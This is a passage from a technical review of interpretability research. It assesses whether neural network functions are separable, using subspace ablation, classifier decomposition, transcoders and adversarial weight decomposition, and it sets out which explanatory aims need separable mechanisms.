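Anti and DM1 are also a favourable pair. Saha and colleagues chose them because they require different computations, and tested three of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven tasks. The other two pairs match DM1 with variants of the same comparison. DlyDM1 adds a delay between the stimuli, and CtxDM1 adds a second set of stimuli to ignore. The index for these two pairs never rose above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

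Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, offer a likely explanation. They found that similar networks reuse the same patterns of activity for different tasks. For example, several tasks that require remembering a direction use one ring of stable states, with a position on the ring for each direction. Networks almost ten times as large still shared such patterns, so a shortage of units was probably not the reason. If DM1 and DlyDM1 use the same machinery for comparing stimuli, damaging that machinery cannot disable one task without impairing the other.

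The functions that can be separated may therefore be steps, such as comparing or remembering, that several tasks share. The index also compares only two tasks at a time. A cut that disables Anti and spares DM1 might impair some of the other nine tasks, just as the transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong might also have been needed for a fourth game.

### Finding similar pictures and sentences

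The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. According to the abstract of Saha and colleagues' paper, content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". But the methods section describes ablation only for the recurrent networks. For the pretrained vision and language models, the researchers searched for similar images or sentences within each block. In the discussion, they say a "natural next step" would be to remove the content block and check whether object recognition suffers. So they haven't shown that removing either block disables one ability in these models and spares the other.

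They combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles to make 640,000 training images. They trained Q so that images of the same scene lay close together in the content block and images in the same style lay close together in the style block. They then looked at the 99 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 new images, made from 100 other scenes and 100 other styles.

The table gives results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the right style in the style block divided by the share in the content block. The content ratio is the equivalent for content. A value of 1 for either ratio means no separation.

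| Kind of map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models gave similar results. The exceptions were the ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, whose ratios stayed between about 1.1 and 1.3 even with linear maps.

For language, Saha and colleagues used paraphrases to represent shared meaning and sentences with the same grammatical template to represent shared syntax. In GPT-2 XL, reordering neurons gave neither block an advantage at finding its own kind of match. With a linear map, the semantic block found the closest syntactic match only about 5% as often as the syntactic block did. The evidence that meaning was separated is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, and a block that recorded vocabulary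 would therefore also match them well.

Like probes, these tests don't show that the model uses the information they find. In the experiments on motion and colour, Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for over three quarters of the variation in the evidence it predicted, and the two were almost perpendicular. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

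For the language models, Saha and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words of a sentence before applying the map. A model like GPT-2 predicts the next token from the vector at the current position, so it never uses this average. Testing separability would require removing the syntactic block at every position and checking whether the model's grammar deteriorates while its handling of meaning stays intact.

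### Could training create the separation?

A flexible enough map can find structure in a network that has learned nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network implements some algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the map and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, and these passed the test perfectly on a task that requires picking the right name.

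They add that the problem doesn't arise if the maps have to be linear, as Saha and colleagues' are. A linear map can still stretch some directions far more than others. In some of the vision experiments, the largest stretch was around 10,000 times the smallest, though the ratio was usually much lower. Such stretching could let differences too small to matter to the network determine which images count as neighbours.

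The map is less likely to mislead researchers in the ablation experiments. Applying an invertible map and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged, so the map affects the network only by determining which directions the researchers remove. If removing those directions disables one task but not another on new trials, the two tasks are separable to that extent, regardless of how the researchers found the directions.

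However, they did select for something close to the result they report. Every 100 rounds of training, they estimated how selective the blocks were and kept the version with the highest estimate, which could inflate the scores somewhat. They ran several controls to check how much separation the procedure might produce by itself.

| Control | Result | Result without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps with the same amounts of stretching (motion and colour) | Index of 0.0009 | 0.261 |
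| Maps trained on shuffled right answers (motion and colour) | Index of 0.010 | 0.261 |
| Maps trained on shuffled content and style labels (Swin-Base) | Ratios close to 1 | 16.1 and 5.3 |

The random maps are a weak control because nobody trained them to find anything. Shuffled answers are a better control because the search is the same, but there is nothing real for it to find. The overlapping tasks, DM1 and DlyDM1, are more informative than either. The networks do perform both tasks, yet the same search with the correct answers produces almost no dissociation.

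Saha and colleagues ran a similar check on images of handwritten digits, where they tried to separate the exact image from the digit it depicts. The method failed, as it should, because the exact image determines the digit. Together, these results make it unlikely that the map created the separation between Anti and DM1.

Saha and colleagues don't establish what the cut removed. The 11-task networks receive a separate input signal for each task, and erasing the signal for Anti might disable it without affecting the machinery that reverses directions. Two tasks could then be separable even if they shared all their machinery. The overlapping tasks count against this explanation, since DM1 and DlyDM1 also have separate signals but could not be separated. But Saha and colleagues trained the map to find directions that carry the answers, so it may have missed those that carry the signals. They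 could settle the question by restoring the signal after the cut and checking whether Anti recovers.

### Dividing a classifier into one part per class

Separability concerns what a network can still do after part of it is removed. Engineers who want to reuse or check pieces of a network may care more about whether each piece works by itself. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition for this purpose. It divides a classifier into one smaller network per class. Each smaller network scores how well an input fits its class, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction.

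Lee and colleagues require the combined parts to preserve the original classifier's decisions near its class boundaries, where a small change to the input would change the answer. High overall agreement can hide failures there. If the parts always agreed with the original on an easy 80% of inputs but disagreed on half of the rest, overall agreement would still be 90%. They therefore test the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the classifier's top two scores, and allow disagreement on at most 10% of them.

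The parts must also differ from one another, because otherwise 14 copies of the original network would pass. Lee and colleagues measure the overlap of two parts with the Jaccard index and set a limit of 0.5. Each part must also leave out at least 30% of the network. They kept the weights fixed and trained masks that switched off half of the neurons or channels for each class. A channel is a group of units that applies one filter across an image.

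| Classifier and data | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, encyclopedia entries in 14 classes | 5.2% | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT-small, news in 4 classes | 21.3% | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34, images in 10 classes | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fail |
| DeiT-small, the same images | Over the limit | Within the limit | Fail |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decisions when divided in this way and that vision models frequently don't. Their results support a narrower claim, since the language models passed on only one of two tasks and both vision models were tested on the same set of images, where they failed. BERT-small passed on one task and failed on the other, so architecture can't fully explain the difference. The researchers suggest that with only four classes, each part has to handle a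 wider range of inputs, but they note that the two language tasks also differ in other ways.

Other ways of choosing the parts show why the definition needs both requirements. When Lee and colleagues removed individual weights with the pruning method Wanda, the parts' outputs differed from the original network's on only 1% of the inputs near the boundaries. But the overlap was 0.99, so they had found almost the same smaller network 14 times. The masks that best preserved the vision models' decisions also overlapped almost completely.

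However, the limit on overlap is lenient. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its neurons and together use three quarters, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap in the successful case was 0.36, so the parts were about as distinct as random halves. They may still be well chosen, because a random half might not preserve the decisions. But they can't be removed separately, because deleting the neurons for one class would also delete about half of the neurons for every other class.

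Some of the parts are also poor classifiers on their own. Near the boundaries, the worst of the 14 disagreed with the original about its own class 51% of the time, compared with under 2% for the best. The combination still passes because the other parts can outvote a bad one. An engineer who wanted to reuse a single part would need to test it separately, since the result for the whole set is little evidence of how well that part works alone.

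Lee and colleagues measure overlap in neurons and channels, so their test can miss the kind of separation in the opening example. A vision model that fails the test might still use different directions for cats and lorries. Someone could check this by replacing the masks with maps like those of Saha and colleagues, removing the directions for cats, and seeing whether the model still recognises lorries.

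## Splitting a language model's weights into parts

Saha and colleagues had to choose two functions before they could search for directions that separate them. A researcher who doesn't yet know what functions a language model contains needs a method that can find parts without being given a list of functions. The most popular methods of this kind split up the model's activations. A newer family splits up the model's weights and is explicitly based on the assumption that networks are modular. These newer methods might therefore identify separate parts even in a network that has none, so their results need an extra check.

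### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where each d is a direction in the dictionary and each a is the strength of one feature, with nearly all the strengths at zero on any one token. This gives a researcher a list of what the network represents at one point in its computation. It doesn't tell her which weights produced those features or what later layers do with them.

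A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few directions, so researchers can run the network with the transcoder in place of the block. A per-layer transcoder approximates one block, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several blocks.

Researchers can then link the features into an attribution graph, as Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2025. The graph's nodes are the features active on a single prompt, and each connection estimates how much one feature contributed to another, for instance by multiplying the first feature's strength by the second one's sensitivity to it. In an invented example, if a "royal woman" feature has strength 4 and each unit of it raises a "female pronoun" feature by 0.5, the connection has a value of 2.

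These estimates can mislead because sensitivity describes only small changes. An attention head that already gives 99% of its attention to one word hardly responds to a small change in that word's features, but deleting those features might shift its attention entirely to other words. The graph alone also isn't enough to compute the model's output, because it records how strongly parts influenced each other but not the rules by which they did so.

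The features themselves have known faults. One is feature splitting, which Williams and colleagues discuss. In the extreme case, a transcoder could memorise the data by having a separate feature for every training example. A second fault is reconstruction error, which was large even for a dictionary of 16 million directions in GPT-4. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) add in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that dictionaries don't explain how the features' directions are arranged relative to one another.

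A transcoder is also much wider than the block it imitates and often uses a different nonlinear function. It can therefore compute things that the block cannot, and it may reach the right output by a different method from the network's. This also makes the network hard to edit, because a researcher who finds a transcoder feature for female pronouns still doesn't know which of the network's own weights to change.

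### From activations to weights

Braun and colleagues proposed splitting up the weights directly. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for simpler vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. Suppose a network uses many neurons in several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that a single parameter component still implements this fact, and that removing that component should not change the network's output on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact. The fact would then be separable without being localised in any neuron, head or layer.

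Their first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated how much each component mattered for a given input, kept only the highest-ranked ones and trained those to reproduce the network's output. In three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One network computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers.

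The method took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for real language models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used smaller pieces and removed them at random to test whether each was needed. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues also removed pieces chosen to do as much damage as possible. They used this version, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition, to decompose a whole language model except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

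They assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms, or doesn't use them all to the same degree, on every input. They argue that a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input would not be modular, and "Without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units." They also say that components which meet all their requirements would be strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms. They add in a footnote that one would first need to "accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist" outside toy networks.

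The assumption here is input sparsity, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for separability. It is a reason to expect this particular method to work on a network, but a network that violated it might still have separable parts of another kind.

### How adversarial decomposition works

The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the input points along its read direction, V_c, and adds that multiple of its write direction, U_c, to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An extra component, the remainder, holds whatever the pieces don't capture, and training pushes it towards zero.

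Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the network's weights | Parts made of weights that the network doesn't have |
| Few pieces are needed on any input | Divisions in which every piece is always in use |
| The other pieces can be removed in any combination | Pieces that look unnecessary only because they cancel out |
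| Each piece is simple | Calling the whole network one piece |

A second network, trained at the same time, reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. The method then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Whatever values of r the method tries, the model's probabilities for the next token should stay close to the original ones. Training also penalises the total importance, so the second network can't play safe by declaring every piece necessary.

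Limiting each piece to rank one isn't enough to meet the fourth requirement, because a single rank-one piece can contain two unrelated circuits. Training therefore penalizes pieces more heavily if they are often needed. A piece needed at n positions in a batch adds roughly n × log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One piece needed 512 times adds about 4,600, while two pieces needed 256 times each add about 4,100 together, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this formula largely because it worked and don't claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

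### A layer with two pieces

Suppose a layer takes two numbers, a and b, and doubles both. There are many ways to split its weights into two rank-one pieces. In the obvious one, piece A doubles a and piece B doubles b. In another, piece C writes a + b to both outputs, while piece D writes a − b to the first and b − a to the second. Both pairs add up to the same weights.

| Input (a, b) | Correct output | A | B | C | D |
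|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (3, −3) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 6) | (0, 0) | (0, 6) | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| (3, 3) | (6, 6) | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (6, 6) | (0, 0) |

If the inputs usually look like the first two rows, A and B are the better division, because each input needs only one of them but would need both C and D. If a and b are usually equal, C and D are the better division, because C alone is enough. The parts therefore depend on both the weights and the text that researchers use for the decomposition.

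Suppose that later layers ignore the first output, and the input is (3, 0). The correct second output is 0. C adds 3 to it and D subtracts 3, so removing both leaves it at 0. If we only tested removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together, we would conclude that the network needed neither C nor D. But removing D alone changes the output to 3, so both count as needed under the third requirement. A and B count as unnecessary because neither contributes to the second output on this input.

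Random removals would detect this error, but they greatly underestimate such errors when there are many pieces. If the method keeps random fractions of C and D, the second output is wrong by 1 on average and by 3 at worst. With 50 pieces that each add 3 and 50 that each subtract 3, the contributions mostly cancel under random removals and the typical error is about 9, but keeping all the additions and removing all the subtractions gives an error of 150. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to search for harmful removals, as well as random ones. When they trained with random removals alone, the optimiser could later find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random.

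The third requirement also rules out splitting the weights into a look-up table. Someone could invent a separate component for each training text, choose its weights so that it alone gives the right output for that text, and label it unnecessary for every other text. One more component could make all the components add up to the network's real weights. This look-up table would score perfectly if the test kept only the necessary component, but it wouldn't explain how the network works. It fails when the test leaves some of the other components on, because they interfere.

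### What the pieces reproduce

The model had four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside its token vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues let the method split the 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 pieces. It used 9,972, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, were needed at each position in the text.

To see how much this leaves out, they measured the model's prediction error with different pieces in place, then found the point in training when the original model had the same error.

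| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Share of the original training that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The pieces called necessary thus perform as well as a model that has had about an eighth of the training. Most of what a language model learns late in training changes its average error only slightly, and the decomposition misses much of it.

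Bushnaq and colleagues compared their weight pieces with transcoders by training transcoders on the same model and replacing all four MLP blocks at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, the pieces increased the error less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, however they counted the parts. This comparison gives the pieces an advantage, because their training rewards the right final output, while a transcoder's training normally rewards the right output at its own layer.

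When the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final output, the advantage disappeared, but a different one emerged. Each transcoder can read either the original residual stream or the stream as altered by the transcoders below it. The table shows the increase in prediction error for per-layer transcoders trained in each way.

| Replacement | Tested as it was trained | Tested the other way |
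|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Weight pieces | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had apparently come to depend on conditions that held only during their training, such as the errors of the transcoders below them. The weight pieces were much more stable. Their training had already included many kinds of partial removal, so the test was closer to their training conditions, but we would still expect this stability from parts of the network's own computation.

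The evidence that the method avoids feature splitting is mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it eight times as many pieces in the largest decomposition as in the smallest, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one above). The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that the method doesn't split features merely because more pieces are available. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that 57.0% of features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a large one, compared with 2.7% of weight pieces. But a piece with no close match also counts as unsplit, and weight pieces from different runs don't resemble each other much.

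### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a rank-one piece of an attention layer's weights can cover all the layer's heads. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every piece of the query and key weights involved more than one head. They regard this as only weak evidence that heads share computation, so they also tested what particular pieces do.

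One query piece and one key piece were active on over 96% of tokens and together produced attention to recent words, most strongly in one head and more weakly in others. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect on it. The heads mostly read from and wrote to different directions in the stream, so they weren't simply duplicating one another. A researcher who labelled the strongest head "the previous-token head" would miss the parts of the mechanism in the other heads. She would also miss this head's other functions, since only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous word.

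Some mechanisms were closer to being confined to a single head. Another query piece, which responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems", worked with a key piece that responded to "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". They did this mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in a second. The detector was crude and sometimes connected a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

These results suggest one reason why circuits made of whole heads were so unspecific in Li and Subramani's experiments. If one head takes part in several jobs and one job uses several heads, removing heads will damage many tasks at once even if the jobs are separable.

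### Why the princess lost her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces that mattered for this prediction and drew an attribution graph of them. Two routes contributed most. One carries the information that the princess is female through the last layer's attention to the position of "lost". The other detects that "lost" is a verb and makes a pronoun more likely. When the researchers removed a piece at the end of the first route, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

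How many pieces the explanation needs depends on the test. The table gives the probability of "her" for two versions of the graph.

| How the researchers chose the pieces | Number | Only these pieces on | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what works when all other pieces are off | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| By what withstands adversarial removal of the others | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

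The six pieces lie almost exactly on the two main routes and give a short, convincing explanation. But they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because the search left out the pieces that support other words. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small similarly gave right answers by omitting most of what the network does. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem probably affects much of the research on circuits, since most searches don't test the effect of restoring the omitted parts in other combinations.

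The graph of 150 pieces is better, but it also explains only part of the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues chose its pieces to make "her" likely, and with only those pieces on, "her" becomes certain. So the graph doesn't show why the real model gives 41% of its probability to other words. They also haven't worked out what most of the 150 pieces do, and one piece on the main route responds to scientific text as well as to female names.

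The prompt "The prince lost" gave a graph of 160 pieces, which shares 95 pieces, at the same positions, with the princess prompt's graph of 150. The small graph for the prince prompt also has six pieces on two routes. The four that carry information from "prince" respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. With only these six pieces on, the model predicted "his" even for the princess prompt. The model may use "his" by default and need a separate route for "her".

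### Editing one piece by hand

A good decomposition should let researchers change one behaviour by changing the pieces responsible for it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)". They found six pieces in one MLP block that responded to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere, such as a colon introducing a list. They kept the read direction of one of these pieces and replaced its write direction with the one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face.

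Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit's side effects with those of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. They say they picked this task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to it. The edit shows that a researcher can sometimes predict what changing a piece will do, which adapters don't offer, but training an adapter on about a thousand examples would give her fewer side effects.

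### Would the method find parts in any network?

The training penalises pieces for being needed, so it isn't surprising that few of them are, and the figure of 2.1% is poor evidence of modularity on its own. The second network is another reason for doubt. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses, and it receives the text after each position as well as before. A network of that size could in principle compute what the model will predict and help to produce the answer through its choice of pieces.

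The experiments on toy networks partly address this objection, because Braun and colleagues knew the right parts beforehand and the first version of the method found them. But those networks had separate mechanisms, so the experiments test only whether the method finds parts that exist. Researchers would also need to run it on networks without separate mechanisms. If it split a network with random weights into equally few and equally simple parts, its results on trained networks would be much weaker evidence that those networks have separate mechanisms.

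The most demanding check on the language model is adversarial removal, in which an optimiser searches for harmful removals among the pieces labelled unnecessary. This check also makes it harder to build the answer into the choice of pieces. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved when the optimiser had longer to search, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

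| Steps of optimisation | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, so the last two results are far worse than guessing. The decomposition fails its own third requirement if that requirement is applied strictly.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In superposition, mechanisms that aren't in use still add a little noise. Suppose 500 of them each add 0.01 to a result and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Together they cancel, but an optimiser that removes only the subtractions shifts the result by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues try to prevent this by making the optimiser use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tune them to one text.

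This reply is reasonable, but it makes the test hard to fail, because researchers can blame any breakdown on letting the optimiser search for too long. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it for the removals people are likely to make in practice. That would be a fair standard if researchers specified those removals, and how much damage is acceptable, before running the test.

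Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether the method finds the same pieces when it starts from different random settings. They matched each piece with its most similar counterpart in another run and averaged the similarities, where 1 means the directions are identical.

| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Write directions of weight pieces | 0.48 |
| Read directions of weight pieces | 0.52 |
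| The same directions before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |

Pieces from different runs agree much more than chance would predict, but much less than they would if every run had found a single true set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions. If so, the disagreement is evidence against a unique decomposition but not against separability. But low agreement is also what we would expect if the pieces were partly artifacts of the method, and comparing runs this way can't distinguish the two explanations. One test that could is to take two pieces, from different runs, that supposedly do the same job, remove each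 in turn, and see whether the model changes in the same way. High agreement would not show that the pieces are real either, since the transcoders agreed best when trained in the usual way, and a method can produce the same error on every run.

Edits are the third check, and the emoticon result was only a modest success. Later researchers tried harder ones.

### Erasing "np" and "pd"

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing power. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026), Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation needed by looking only for the pieces that handle chosen inputs. They put everything else in a large remainder. The optimiser can remove any amount of this remainder on the chosen inputs, so the pieces must be able to handle those inputs without it. The remainder stays fully on for other text.

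The researchers first extracted the pieces that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only those pieces handled CSS fairly well, with a divergence of about 0.6. It did badly on everything else, and often repeated the word "the" when given English.

Although the 1,638 pieces are enough to handle CSS on their own, many of them also help with other text, so deleting them all would have harmed much more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for pieces that were rarely active on other text. One of them responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such pieces damaged the model's performance on CSS but not on other languages.

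Vigouroux and Sharkey's strongest result is a double dissociation between two common, closely related lines of Python that a 12-layer model had memorised, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Their method found 248 pieces for the two lines. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. By removing the pieces specific to one completion, they could erase it and leave the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a divergence below 0.01.

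The side effects were low partly because the training rewarded pieces that interfered little with other text. When the researchers ran the method on the two phrases alone, the pieces still reproduced the completions correctly, but removing them did heavy damage on other text. But the training could not have created the separation by itself, because the pieces are part of the network's own weights and the network did keep working without them.

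Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces and rescaled them. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within ordinary code, while most other predictions hardly changed. The training had not rewarded this result, and they report trying the swap only on these two pairs. The result is therefore much better evidence that the method had found something the network uses than the sparsity of the pieces is.

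Different runs also agreed more closely here than in the full decomposition. In the four-layer model, separate runs on the same two phrases found very similar pieces, especially in their read directions. Of the 77 pieces the method found for both phrases together, 69 closely matched a piece it found for one of the phrases alone. The full decomposition had to divide up thousands of behaviours at once, which may be why its runs agreed less.

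Vigouroux and Sharkey say that two memorised completions are an easy case. Knowledge that a model can express in many ways, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, would be harder to capture with two prompts. They also warn that if a network can do a task in two ways, the pieces may include only one, and the remainder may absorb the other.

### GPT-2 small, and larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai decomposed all 72 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026). They tied each piece to a feature in the activations, as a sparse autoencoder would, and switched the piece on only when its feature was active. They trained the pieces to reproduce the output of each matrix rather than the model's final output.

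Cao and colleagues found pieces for several steps of the name-completion circuit, in heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Pieces in two earlier heads that signal a repeated name were among the strongest inputs to a later head that steers attention away from that name. Removing one pair of pieces from the later head largely stopped it from steering attention away. This is useful support for the 2022 account from a method that doesn't search for circuits, but Cao and colleagues knew which heads to inspect, so the test was not blind.

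They also applied their method to one matrix in each of two larger models and compared it with their own runs of adversarial decomposition. In the first test, they gave a language model five texts, four of which activated a piece, and had it pick the one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.20. In the second test, they removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the damage was confined to that feature. A score of 1 is no better than removing random pieces.

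| Model | Odd one out: Cao and colleagues | Odd one out: adversarial | Removal: Cao and colleagues | Removal: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial pieces made no more sense to the judge than random groups of texts. A competitor ran these tests, on single matrices rather than a whole model, so better settings might have helped. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves say the settings need extensive tuning. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that what worked on a four-layer model will work on models with more layers.

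Cao and colleagues' own method does better partly because it has fewer requirements. They dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that unused pieces can be removed in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Without these requirements, little prevents the method from splitting features or building something like the look-up table. A piece can be easy to label without being part of the network's own computation. Their removal test offers some protection against this because it changes the actual weights, but it measures effects on features, not on what the model can do.

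These experiments used models far smaller than the largest ones. The 72 matrices of GPT-2 small hold about 85 million weights, and a model with a trillion weights would be nearly 12,000 times as large. If the number of pieces grew in proportion, there would be about five billion, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers would depend on automatic labels. Bushnaq and colleagues already had a language model label their 10,000 most active pieces. When they checked some by hand, they found that the labels left out part of what the pieces did.

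## Which aims of explanation need separable mechanisms

How much separability an explanation needs depends on what people want it for. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to write malware needs that ability to be separable from the model's other abilities. This separability isn't necessary if the developer only wants an alarm when somebody asks for malware.

In the table, "localisation" can be to neurons, attention heads, directions in a network's activations, or pieces of its weights. Separability can fail mildly, as in a watch, where each wheel has its own function but the watch stops if any wheel is removed. The entries in the table are for a more severe failure, in which every part does a little of everything.

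| Aim | Claims it needs | What is left if psychological correspondence fails | What is left if separability fails | What is left if only uniqueness fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the full algorithm | Localisation and, in large networks, input sparsity | Nearly everything, though the algorithm may be hard to put into words | Rough summaries | Several accounts, which researchers must show to be equivalent |
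| Explain one output | Input sparsity, for a short explanation | An explanation in terms of the network's own features | A list of contributors, with no fair way to divide the credit | Several partial explanations |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | None, though localisation helps with unfamiliar failures | Nearly everything | Predictions from past behaviour, which are weak on rare cases | Everything, where the rival accounts agree |
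| Detect a state such as deception | Psychological correspondence, if the state is a psychological one | Detectors for narrower things, such as harmful requests | Everything, if a probe can still read the state | Everything |
| Edit one behaviour alone | Separability | Edits to behaviour, but not to "beliefs" | Edits with side effects | Nearly everything, after a check for backups |
| Show that a dangerous mechanism is absent | Localisation, a complete inventory of parts and a way to recognise the danger | Searches for forms of the danger that people already know | Limits on how often the behaviour occurs in tests | A search that has to allow for other divisions |
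| Ascribe beliefs or goals | Psychological correspondence, unless behaviour is enough | Ascriptions based on behaviour | Ascriptions of whole clusters of beliefs | Everything |

### Recovering the full algorithm

Recovering an algorithm doesn't strictly require separable mechanisms, but each step has to happen somewhere identifiable. For a person to follow the algorithm in a network with billions of weights, only a few parts can matter at a time. The steps don't have to match everyday concepts. For example, researchers worked out how a network did clock arithmetic even though it used Fourier transforms.

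Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should expect this aim to fail. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. Large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Scientists understand other complex systems through their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules.
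3. A model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases where dangers often arise.

Therefore researchers should study networks from the top down, starting with high-level properties.

They also cite the field's past results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers, which suggests to them that organisation matters more than individual components.

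The weather is a doubtful model for a neural network. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because molecules are interchangeable, but swapping two of a network's weights could change which facts it gets right. The argument from length is also incomplete. A street map of London is too detailed to memorise, but a driver can look up one route and ignore the rest, as long as traffic elsewhere seldom affects her. A very long explanation of a network would be usable in the same way if the network's parts interacted weakly. So size alone doesn't rule out reverse engineering, and the argument needs a further premise about separability.

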